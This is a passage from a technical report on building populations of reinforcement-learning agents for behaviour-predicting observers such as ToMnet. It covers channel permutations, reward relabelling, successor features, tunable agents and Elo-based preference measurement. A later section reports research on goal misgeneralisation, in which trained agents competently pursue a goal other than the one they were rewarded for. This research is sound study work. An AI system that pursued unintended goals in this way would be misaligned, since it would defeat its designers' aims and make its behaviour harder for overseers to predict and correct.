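In each maze, the copy does what the original does in the other maze. The two agents earn different amounts in each maze, but both average 0.743 per episode if the two mazes are equally common.

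If blue is on the left in 90% of episodes, the condition on starting states fails, and the two agents are no longer equally good at their tasks. The original earns 0.62 on average and the copy 0.86. The copy still behaves in each maze as the original would in the relabelled one, because this depends only on how the maze responds to actions.

### Objects that are not interchangeable

The corridor shows what happens when objects differ in position, and differences in frequency cause the same problem. If blue always lies in a corner during training, the network may learn to search the corners first. A pink-preferring copy would then search the corners too, even if pink is never there. The copy's behaviour is still well defined, so an observer can be tested on it. But we can no longer assume that it behaves like a network trained on pink, which would have had no reason to visit corners.

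Danger can break the symmetry in a more basic way. Suppose that approaching the orange object throws the agent back to its starting square. If researchers swap the blue and orange channels of a blue-preferring network, the copy will walk towards orange, be thrown back, and may keep trying until time runs out. The original was never thrown back on its way to blue, so the copy's path doesn't match the original's path in any relabelled maze. If the danger is only a penalty in the reward function, the proof still works, but σ moves the penalty from orange to blue, so the copy avoids blue and treats orange as harmless. Researchers who want every agent in the population to avoid orange have to leave the orange channel in place.

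ToMnet's subgoal is an object of this kind, and Rabinowitz and colleagues permuted only the other four objects. Swapping the subgoal's channel with the blue object's would make the agent go to the blue object first, which would end the episode.

Pixel images have colour channels, usually red, green and blue, rather than object channels. Swapping the red and blue channels turns a red object blue and leaves black and grey unchanged, so it can substitute for swapping object channels if the objects are pure red and pure blue. However, it also turns yellow, a mixture of red and green, into cyan, a colour that may be new to the network. To exchange a cross for a ring, researchers would have to redraw the image before the network receives it, because reordering colour channels can't change shapes.

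Even colours that each fill one channel are not always interchangeable. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested which objects agents pursue when the object they trained on is absent. On a black background, agents treated a red line and a green line differently when the alternative was a yellow gem. The difference disappeared with a grey background, which made the lines visible in all three channels, but the agents also became much less capable. Before permuting colours, researchers should therefore check that agents trained on each colour behave alike.

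### Outputs that name objects

An agent's moves do not refer to objects, but its other outputs can. In their later experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was. For each of the five objects, the agent's network gave a probability for each of the 121 squares and one for the object being absent. ToMnet then had to predict these reports from the agent's behaviour.

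Suppose the copy with blue and pink swapped sees a pink object in the top-left corner. The mark arrives in the channel for blue, so the network reports that blue is in the top-left corner. The report is wrong only because of its label. To correct it, researchers have to apply the permutation to the outputs as well, so that the copy's belief about object k is

belief_σ(k | s) = belief(σ(k) | σs)

where σ(k) is the channel in which object k reaches the network. The copy's belief about pink is then whatever the network reports for blue.

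Rabinowitz and colleagues describe reordering the inputs but do not mention the reports. If the reports kept their original labels, three of every four agents would appear to confuse some objects. An observer could probably learn to predict these mislabelled reports, because each agent's confusion is consistent. But the experiment was about false beliefs, and some of them would then come from how the researchers built the agents. The other targets avoid this problem, because researchers can read the agent's moves and the object it consumes directly from the real maze.

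### Agents that permuting does not change

A blind agent's only inputs are its own previous action and its latest reward, so there are no object channels to reorder. Before the last step, the agent receives only the penalties for moves and collisions and the 1 for the subgoal, which are the same for all four copies. The reward that differs between copies arrives on the step that ends the episode, and the agent's memory does not carry over to the next one, so the agent cannot use that reward to tell which object it is supposed to prefer.

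All four copies of a blind network therefore receive the same inputs and take each path with the same probability. In symbols, if h is everything the agent has received so far, then σh = h and

π_σ(a | h) = π(a | σh) = π(a | h)

The four blind agents made from one network share the same policy and differ only in their labels. Training could not have made them different, because the objects' positions are random and a blind agent is as likely to reach pink as blue. Of the 120 agents in ToMnet's main training set, 40 were blind and came from ten networks, so the set contained at most 90 different policies. In the full training population of 800, the four blind conditions account for 160 agents with at most 40 different policies.

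This explains why ToMnet's summary of a blind agent contained nothing about its preferred object. No observer could do better, since any guess based on the behaviour of one of the four copies would be right a quarter of the time. Not knowing the preferred object does not lower the prediction score, because an observer can forecast what a blind agent will do without it. The summaries of sighted agents, by contrast, formed four groups in a roughly tetrahedral arrangement, with about equal distances between them. This is more or less what one would expect when the groups contain the same networks with their channels reordered.

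The copies of a sighted agent can also be indistinguishable for part of an episode, because they all receive the same input and act alike until one of the reordered objects comes into view. This period may last for much of the walk to the subgoal.

Permuting the object channels produces different agents only if the network attaches a fixed meaning to each channel. Ordinary networks do, but some networks that can see the objects do not. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) describes agents that accept their inputs in any order and work out what each input means from how that input changes over time. It tests them by reshuffling the inputs in the middle of an episode. If such an agent's inputs were the object channels, reordering them would leave its actions unchanged, so its permuted copies would all be the same agent.

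*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) studies trained agents that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours. The colours can be permuted in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. The paper makes the agents symmetric under these permutations and compares their play before and after. Before this step, a network could have up to 120 permuted copies with different habits. Afterwards, the copies all play the same way, because relabelling the colours changes only the colour names in the network's play.

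### Leaving out blue goals

Brown and Young instead used the same kind of symmetry to avoid training agents they considered redundant. Their agents trained on images of mazes, first to reach one coloured shape and then, in most cases, another. The first goal could be any of 12 objects, in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes. For the second goal, they left out the four blue objects. They reasoned that red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so a blue second goal would give the same results as a red one.

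Leaving out blue reduced the number of two-stage agents from 144 to 96. Each of the 48 missing combinations has a counterpart in the set. For example, training on a red cross and then a blue ring corresponds to training on a blue cross and then a red ring. Swapping colour channels doesn't change how the agent and the walls look, because grey and black have equal values in all three channels. Black objects have no such counterpart, and Brown and Young trained on them in both stages.

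This argument concerns training, so the proof about finished policies is not enough. Swapping the red and blue channels of an image has the same effect as swapping the network's first-layer weights for those channels instead. θ denotes a network's initial weights, and Pθ denotes the same weights with the red and blue parts exchanged. If training on red from θ produces a certain network, then training on blue from Pθ, with the same mazes recoloured and the same random choices, produces that network with its red and blue parts exchanged. A training run draws its initial weights at random without regard to colour, so θ and Pθ are equally likely. Over many seeds, training on blue must therefore produce the same range of agents as training on red, with the colours exchanged.

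The argument does not apply to a single seed, because one seed gives one θ, whose red and blue parts are different random numbers. If researchers train one agent on red and another on blue from the same θ, the two agents are not mirror images and may develop different habits purely by chance.

Chance can have a large effect. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background. In a later test, each agent chose between a yellow line, which had the right shape, and a red gem, which had the right colour. Roughly half of the agents pursued each object, and the researchers could not explain why. If training on a blue line gave the same even split, a researcher who trained one agent on red and one on blue would have a 50% chance of getting one that follows shape and one that follows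 colour, even though the two colours are symmetric.

Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the symmetries among their many training sequences play a similar role to extra seeds. That is reasonable for results averaged over dozens of agents, because random differences between runs partly cancel out. It is much less convincing for their case studies, which compare two or three individual agents.

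Brown and Young's results fit the symmetry reasonably well but test it only weakly. They fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature of a goal shapes an agent's later preferences. The strengths were 4.84 for blue and 4.52 for red, against 1.59 for black. However, red appeared as a second goal and blue did not, so the two estimates come from different kinds of training. Green also fills a single channel, but its strength was only 2.75, and no agent had trained with a green goal. The model's estimates of how features interact fit the symmetry less well. For instance, the interaction with the cross shape was −0.41 for red and −0.13 for blue. Without repeated seeds, it is impossible to tell whether this gap is due to chance.

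The training argument also gives a stronger reason to accept ToMnet's copies. If initial weights are drawn the same way for every object channel, swapping the blue and pink channels of a blue-preferring network gives exactly the network that training on pink would have produced from a different, equally likely starting point. Taken alone, a pink-preferring copy is therefore as typical of pink-trained networks as one actually trained on pink. It differs from a newly trained network only in that it is not independent of the original.

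### Other permutations

No later study appears to have used permuted copies of trained networks to enlarge a population for an observer. The most closely related work is on zero-shot coordination, where symmetries make it harder for separately trained agents to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones and get no reward when paired. Other-play randomly relabels the game for each agent independently in every training episode. The agents then can't coordinate on an arbitrary choice among the nine, so they learn to choose the lever with the 0.9 reward.

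Hu and colleagues permuted during training to get one policy that works with all the relabelled versions of its partner, whereas Rabinowitz and colleagues permuted after training to get several agents from one policy. The relabellings in other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, leave the rewards unchanged, while those in ToMnet's population move the reward to another object.

Relabellings that leave the reward unchanged could also help build populations. An agent that always pulls lever 3 and its copy that always pulls lever 7 have the same reward and the same skill, but an observer has to predict different actions for each. ToMnet's four object channels can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which leave the preferred object in place. These six copies have the same favourite but may respond differently to the other three objects, because a trained network rarely ignores all three equally.

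The choice of channel orderings matters even when researchers want only one copy for each preference. Suppose a blue-preferring network sometimes takes green by mistake. If each copy swaps the blue channel with one other channel, green is the second choice of three of the four agents. An observer could then learn to expect green whenever an agent misses its favourite, a pattern that comes only from the choice of swaps. Shifting all four channels round by one, two or three places avoids this, because each object is then the second choice of exactly one agent.

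Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle. Mirroring the room leaves the task unchanged if the robot's moves are mirrored too, so that "left" becomes "right". ToMnet's mazes also have this symmetry because their walls and objects are placed at random. Mirroring would turn an agent that follows walls on its right into one that follows walls on its left, the same difference that ToMnet learned to detect among the agents without memory. A square grid has eight such symmetries, counting rotations. Combining these with the 24 orderings of the object channels would give up to 192 agents from one training run, all with the same underlying network.

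## Reusing experience or one network for many rewards

Permuting a trained network's inputs produces agents that want different objects but pursue them in the same way. An agent that values green half as much as blue needs training on a new reward, unless the original network learned to act as if one object were worth half as much as another. Researchers can avoid a full training run for each new reward by recomputing the rewards in recorded experience or by training a single network to serve many rewards.

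### Three kinds of relabelling

"Relabelling" can mean three things, each with a different effect on an agent. Suppose researchers have a network that goes to blue and want an agent that goes to pink.

| Operation | What changes | New training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward relabelling | The rewards in recorded experience | Yes | A new agent learns to go to pink |
| Changing the agent's label | The researchers' note of what the agent prefers | No | The agent still goes to blue |
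| ToMnet's "reward permutations" | The order of the object channels | No | The same network goes to pink |

Rabinowitz and colleagues use the phrase "reward permutations" in the appendix that describes their permuted copies. The phrase is easy to misread because no network received a new reward.

Relabelling an agent is sometimes right, for instance when a network trained on blue turns out to choose green. The new label matters only when researchers group agents by preference.

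### How reward relabelling works

A recorded step has the form (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Relabelling replaces r with the value of another reward function, which gives

(s, a, r′(s, a, s′), s′)

The rest of the record stays valid because an agent's goal influences its actions but not how the environment responds to them, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hindsight Experience Replay*.

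The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn one policy from actions that another policy chose. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives the reason: an agent with the new goal would in general have acted differently in the same states. PPO does not qualify, because it learns from the current policy's own recent actions. Q-learning does. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, by repeating the update

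Q(s, a) ← r′(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This formula doesn't use the next action in the record, so it doesn't matter what the recorded agent was trying to do. Learning only from a fixed set of records, without acting in the environment, is called offline reinforcement learning.

An example corridor has four squares, with blue on square 1 and green on square 4. Reaching either object ends the episode, each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and γ is 1. We can label the three recorded steps with two different rewards.

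| Recorded step | Reward if blue is worth 1 | Reward if green is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From square 2 left to square 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| From square 2 right to square 3 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| From square 3 right to square 4 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Considering only recorded moves, the blue rewards give Q(2, left) = 0.99 and Q(3, right) = −0.01. Q(2, right) is therefore −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02, so the agent goes left from square 2. The green rewards give Q(2, left) = −0.01 and Q(2, right) = −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, so the agent goes right. The same three steps produce two agents with different preferences.

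However, the record contains no move left from square 3. If an episode starts there, the agent trained on blue goes right and consumes green because it has learned no other move from that square. An observer would conclude that it prefers green.

A neural network causes a different problem, because it estimates values even for moves missing from its training data. Suppose it estimates that going left from square 3 is worth 2, more than any reward in the corridor. Q(2, right) then becomes 1.99, and the blue-trained agent walks back and forth between squares 2 and 3 until time runs out. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that counter such errors by lowering the estimated values of actions outside the data and raising those of recorded actions.

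Relabelling also requires that the new reward can be calculated from the record and that the episode would have ended at the same point under the new reward. In some item-collecting games, an episode ends as soon as no rewarded items are left. A record from an agent rewarded only for green items may stop before the agent reaches any red ones, so it is of little use for training an agent rewarded for red items.

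### Choosing rewards for old experience

Andrychowicz and colleagues developed relabelling to help a single network learn many goals, with the goal given as part of its input. They tested it on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores at random practically never finds the target and learns nothing from its failures. Their method stores each episode a second time with the row the agent reached as the goal, so a failure at one goal becomes a success at another. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates Q with a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In a maze, an agent that searched for blue but ended at green could use the same method to learn how to reach green.

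This works for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extends it to families of reward functions, such as different weightings of a simulated robot's speed, rotation, height and energy use. For each new trajectory, the algorithm draws candidate rewards at random and calculates what the trajectory would have earned under each. It then relabels the trajectory with the reward under which it beats the largest share of earlier trajectories. This outperformed relabelling with randomly chosen rewards in all five test environments.

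The choice of rewards also affects how well each agent in a population learns. Li and colleagues considered relabelling each trajectory with the reward function that gives it the highest return, but found that if one function always gives higher returns than the others, every trajectory would be assigned to it, whatever the agent did. Agents with other preferences would then have no relabelled experience to learn from. Comparing each trajectory with earlier ones under the same reward avoids this.

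### When the data lack what an agent wants

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, used relabelling to train separate agents from one dataset, which is the closest fit for building a population whose behaviour an observer must predict. Their procedure, ExORL, first lets an exploring agent act for a million steps without any task reward. It then copies the resulting dataset for each reward function, fills in the rewards, and trains a new policy offline on each copy. In a simple maze with four goals, this produced a policy for each goal from the same exploration data.

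They also tested a simulated two-legged walker with rewards for standing, walking and running. Agents trained on one dataset nearly solved standing and walking, but running fell further short of the best possible performance. A simulated cheetah also ran much worse than under the best known policy. The researchers thought the likely cause was too little exploration of high-reward states.

This limit makes it harder to interpret a test of behavioural prediction. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 recorded episodes end at blue and only 10 end at green. The agent trained to reach blue will probably walk straight to it, while the agent trained to reach green may wander or settle for something else. An observer can learn to infer a preference for green from hesitant movement, even though the hesitation comes from the agent's lack of skill. The observer could then fail on a skilled green-seeking agent from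 another source.

Selecting the agents with the highest returns makes the problem worse here, because the low returns come from the data and selection could remove every agent that prefers green. Rabinowitz and colleagues selected agents this way, but from networks that differed in their random seed.

The choice of exploring agent therefore matters. Walker data from an agent learning to stand were useful for standing but not for other tasks. Data collected without a task reward gave 106% better results on average across four tasks. But more exploration does not always help. With a simulated robot arm, purely random movements gave better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which often moved the arm outside the area where it could earn rewards.

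Yarats and colleagues got the best results from an ordinary off-policy algorithm that has no safeguard against misjudging actions missing from the data. They suspect that varied data make such errors less severe.

Before training, researchers can count how often each rewarded event occurs in the data. If the objects are interchangeable, they can add copies of the data with the object channels permuted, which gives all objects equal coverage. After training, they can compare each agent's return with that of an agent trained separately on the same reward. A large gap for only some preferences suggests that the agents differ in competence as well as preference.

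### Successor features

Relabelling still requires training for every new reward. Successor features avoid this by separating what an agent will do from how much each outcome is worth. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the method to Barreto and colleagues (2017). Designers choose a list of features φ, such as whether the agent has just consumed blue, whether it has just consumed green, and whether it has made a move. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Apart from scaling, ToMnet's predictions of where an agent will spend its time are successor features with one feature for each square.

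If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

In the corridor, suppose the agent starts on square 2 and keeps going in the direction of its first move. Going left gives ψ = (1, 0, 1), for one blue object, no green object and one move. Going right gives ψ = (0, 1, 2). These vectors can be used to evaluate both directions for agents with different weights, without further training. With w = (1, 0, −0.01), the values are 0.99 for left and −0.02 for right, as in the table of recorded steps. With w = (0, 1, −0.01), they are −0.01 and 0.98. An agent that values blue at 0.9 and green at 1 but loses 0.2 per move gets 0.7 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so it chooses blue.

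However, ψ depends on what the agent does later. An agent that wants blue and steps right from square 2 should turn back at square 3, which would give ψ(2, right) = (1, 0, 3) instead of (0, 1, 2). To account for this, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) uses a network that also receives a vector z representing the preference. The policy for z chooses the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z, and ψ describes what happens under that same policy. Researchers can then create a new agent by choosing another z.

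The features still limit which preferences the weights can express. Weights on consumed objects, for instance, cannot express a preference for staying near walls. Forward-backward representations avoid hand-picked features by learning two functions from recorded steps. F(s, a, z) represents where the policy for z will go after taking action a in state s, and B(s) represents each state that the policy might visit. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers can find the right z for any bounded reward r by averaging B(s)r(s) over a sample of states, then compute action values as Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these methods outperformed successor features across a wider range of settings.

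In practice the networks are only approximate. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) say that such a method can approximately solve any standard reinforcement learning problem if the networks have enough capacity. Their version produces policies that act partly at random, and can also pursue aims that no ordinary reward can express, such as pure exploration.

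Coverage also matters for finding z. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for consuming green, and this happens in one of every 10,000 recorded states. A sample of 1,000 states will miss it about 90% of the time. All the sampled rewards are then 0, so z is 0, every action has a value of 0, and the resulting agent has no preference.

### Networks that receive preference weights

In *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz (2019) trained a network to act on whatever preference weights it receives as input. At the start of every training episode, they drew new weights at random, used them to calculate the rewards, and gave them to the network so it could learn how to act for each set. They call the result a tunable agent, although in a test of prediction each setting of the weights would count as a separate agent.

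In one experiment, the tunable network collected green, red and yellow items on an 8 × 8 grid, while a second agent collected red ones. The weights set the network's reward for each colour and its reward or penalty when the other agent collected items. Källström and Heintz compared the network at four weight settings with agents trained separately for each setting. The network had trained for 20 million steps and the separate agents for 10 million each.

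| Setting | Weight: own red item | Weight: other agent's item | Red items, tunable | Red items, separate | Steps, tunable | Steps, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 20 | −20 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| Cooperative | 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Fair | 15 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Generous | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 12.9 |

The tunable network's behaviour changed with the weights in the right order, but it did not exactly match that of the agents trained for each setting. It took five times as many red items as the trained agent in the fair setting, and it needed more steps in all four settings. A large change in weights can also have little effect on behaviour, as between the fair and generous settings. In both, the agent gains more if the other agent takes a red item, so it mostly leaves red items alone.

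A separately trained agent is not always a good standard of comparison. In another experiment, the agent had to collect two items on opposite sides of a road with moving cars. One setting penalised each step so heavily that crossing the road was best, even at the risk of a collision. The tunable network crossed and finished in 14.2 steps on average. The separately trained agents often took the long way round and averaged 28.7 steps. Under that setting's rewards and penalties, excluding any for hitting walls, these averages give a total reward of about −124 for the tunable network and −235 for the separate agents. Källström and Heintz concluded that separate training had got stuck on an inferior policy.

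*Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (O'Callaghan and Mannion, 2021) tested the method with two predators hunting a randomly moving prey. One weight rewarded a predator for catching the prey alone and another for catching it with its partner nearby. The predators trained on only five combinations of these weights. They hunted together more often as the weight for joint captures increased, including at values between those five. The trend continued when the researchers added a third predator, although the networks had trained only in pairs. Separately trained predators caught the prey slightly more often.

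Weighted sums of rewards can't express every preference. Suppose an agent can collect three blue items, three green items, or one of each. With positive weights, three of the more valuable colour always beat one of each, so no weights produce an agent that prefers one of each. Malerba and Mannion therefore trained tunable networks on other kinds of preference, such as wanting items of a colour only up to a certain number (*Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, 2021).

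They tested the networks in one fixed maze and listed the most efficient outcomes that any of them reached, meaning those that no other outcome beat in one respect without being worse in another. When a network with limits on the number of items reached one of these outcomes, the outcome was the right one for the network's given preference in only 33% to 45% of cases. For ordinary weighted sums, the figure was about 64% with the largest networks and between 35% and 41% with the smallest. The results come from a single maze, but they show that the preference given to a network can be a poor guide to the preference its behaviour shows, so researchers should measure the latter at every setting they intend to use.

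### Costs and what the agents share

The savings can be large. The experiments used different environments, so their step counts give only a rough idea of the relative costs.

| Method | Steps in the environment | Cost of another reward | What the agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, as for ToMnet's networks | Over 100 million per network | A full training run | The training method |
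| Relabelled data, as in ExORL | 1 million in total | 500,000 training updates, no new steps | Recorded data |
| Tunable network, as in Källström and Heintz | 20 million in total | None | Data, weights and many habits |
| Successor features or forward-backward representations | One recorded dataset | Choosing or calculating z | Data, weights and many habits |

Källström and Heintz provide the fairest comparison, since they trained both separate agents and a tunable network on the same games. The four separate agents took 40 million steps in total in each game, twice as many as the tunable network, and an agent for each further preference would have taken another 10 million.

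Agents trained on the same data also have the same gaps in their experience. If no recorded episode passes through a certain opening in a wall, the agents are unlikely to use that opening, whatever their reward preferences. An observer can then predict that they won't use it without knowing those preferences.

Agents that share a network can have the same habits because they have the same weights. O'Callaghan and Mannion saw an extreme case when they used two copies of one separately trained cooperative predator. The copies often ended up on the same square, where each could see only itself and had no visible partner to hunt with. Because they then received the same image, they made the same moves until the episode ended. The problem disappeared when the two predators came from training runs with different seeds.

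A tunable network given different reward weights is less uniform, but it may still go round obstacles on the same side for every preference. Testing the observer on a new setting of a familiar network therefore shows whether it can handle a new preference, but not whether it can handle an independently trained network. Researchers can test both by training several tunable networks from different seeds and excluding some of them, at every setting, from the observer's training. Training ten networks like Källström and Heintz's would take 200 million steps, about as many as training two of ToMnet's.

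## When the trained goal is not the preference the agent acquires

Training a separate network for each reward avoids the problems of shared data and shared weights, but the resulting agent may still not prefer what it was trained to reach. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross in mazes that contain no other object would earn the same rewards if it had learned to go to anything red, any cross or any object. Researchers who label this agent "prefers red" may be wrong, and they could not detect the mistake from its training record.

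### Several goals fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use the term "training-compatible goal set" for the goals consistent with the rewards in training. They assume a trained agent learns one goal from this set. Which goal it learns depends on the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and chance, because the rewards fit every goal in the set.

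The goals "red" and "cross" lead to different behaviour in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, whereas rewards that differ only by scaling or neutral shaping lead to the same behaviour.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts competently but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for. An agent that loses its skill and gets stuck has a different problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. It requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a second goal that matches the reward during training but not afterwards.

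In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent often could not see the line and so could not have chosen it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that the agent received a shrunken image of the maze, in which the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. They built simpler 5 × 5 mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of these agents still strongly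 preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

More varied training can rule out some of the unintended goals. In another game, Langosco and colleagues always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore coins elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In more complex environments, designers may not know which situations separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training methods that search for situations with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and what the agent earns. If one maze in 10,000 contains both a yellow gem and a yellow line, an agent that confuses them loses almost nothing on average. But its regret in that maze is large, so these methods would train on that maze more often. The paper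 proves that an idealised version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation, while idealised training for the highest average return does not.

### Measuring preferences by paired choices

Brown and Young studied which preferences agents acquire when their training leaves the goal ambiguous. They trained the agents in mazes, which were 8 × 8 grids where each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agents saw the maze as a colour image and learned by PPO, using a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights. The goal was a coloured shape in a random square.

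The first analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. The extended set of 298 adds agents that trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that was not the goal.

For the tests, Brown and Young combined four colours with six shapes to get 24 objects. Green, the circle and the hollow diamond appeared only in these tests. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair for 100 episodes, for a total of 27,600 episodes per agent and about 8.2 million for the extended set.

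They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 10/11, or about 0.91, when A leads by 400 points. Because an agent may reach neither object within the time limit, Brown and Young treated "no goal" as another competitor and fixed its score at 0. The agent is more likely to leave an object with a negative score alone than to pursue it.

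Suppose an agent reaches A first in 60 episodes, B first in 20 and neither in 20. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three comparisons. A beats B by 60 to 20, A beats "no goal" by 60 to 20, and B draws with "no goal" at 20 each. Scores of 191 for A and 0 for B reproduce all three exactly.

This method can always fit a single pair, but it has only 24 scores per agent to fit 276 pairs, so it works only if the agent's choices are reasonably consistent. If an agent strongly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could describe its choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual behaviour in 512 maze agents and found one whose preferences ran in a circle, from cyan to yellow to purple and back to cyan. All three choices were close to even, so they attributed this to chance.

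To check the scores, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups of 69. They fitted the scores to three groups and used them to predict the fourth, repeating this for each group. They correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure, the directional accuracy, excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

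The result means one ranking describes most of an agent's choices. It does not show that anyone can predict an unfamiliar agent, because the scores come from the same agent's other choices. Each object appears in 23 pairs, and about 17 are in the fitting data.

Some of the errors are probably noise. If an agent has no preference and every one of its 100 episodes ends at one of the two objects, the gap between its two rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A pair that only just qualifies is therefore one standard error from a tie, so the object recorded as preferred may not be the one the agent would choose more often in the long run.

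Accidental contact also affects paired choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object and a yellow line in a maze and found that an agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. That rate corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points, so even a full preference would not produce a larger gap in their maze. The rate of accidental contact may be different in Brown and Young's larger mazes, but their agents could also run into one object on the way to the other.

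### What the agents came to prefer

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as red by averaging its scores over all the objects with that feature. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape, possibly because the walls were also black.

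Most objects had negative scores, so the typical agent did not pursue everything it came across. Agents whose goals had included a greater number of different features pursued more objects.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued both blue and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second reward did not select against these preferences, because a maze containing only a red cross never penalises an agent for also liking blue diamonds. The goal "red cross or blue diamond" is therefore in the training-compatible set for the second stage, but a label based on the final reward would omit the blue diamond.

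When an agent had first trained on a different red object, later training on a red cross strengthened its preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. The agent already earned the reward by going to red objects, so it had little to gain from learning about the shape.

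The order of the stages can therefore matter. When the two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it came second than if it came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's predictor, called latent policy gradients, uses an agent's training history rather than its behaviour. It takes the list of goals and any distractors, in order, and predicts what the agent will choose in each of the 276 pairs. ToMnet predicts from past behaviour, with no information about training.

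The method replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's current state is a list w of ten latent variables. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix, that determines how easily the agent learns to value each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent goes to it is

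Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects a and b, the probability of choosing a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Training in the model increases the probability of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for randomness weighted by τ:

J = Π + τ · [−Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π)]

The derivative of J with respect to Π is 1 + τ ln((1 − Π)/Π), which simplifies to 1 − τv because (1 − Π)/Π equals e^(−v). The goal's value, v, therefore stops changing at 1/τ. With Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698, the final value is 1.43 and the chance of reaching the goal is 81%.

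Without a distractor, every update changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. If training continues until the value is 1/τ, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The lists w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane (a line for two latent variables, a plane for three). The formula projects w onto this hyperplane, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training then projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal.

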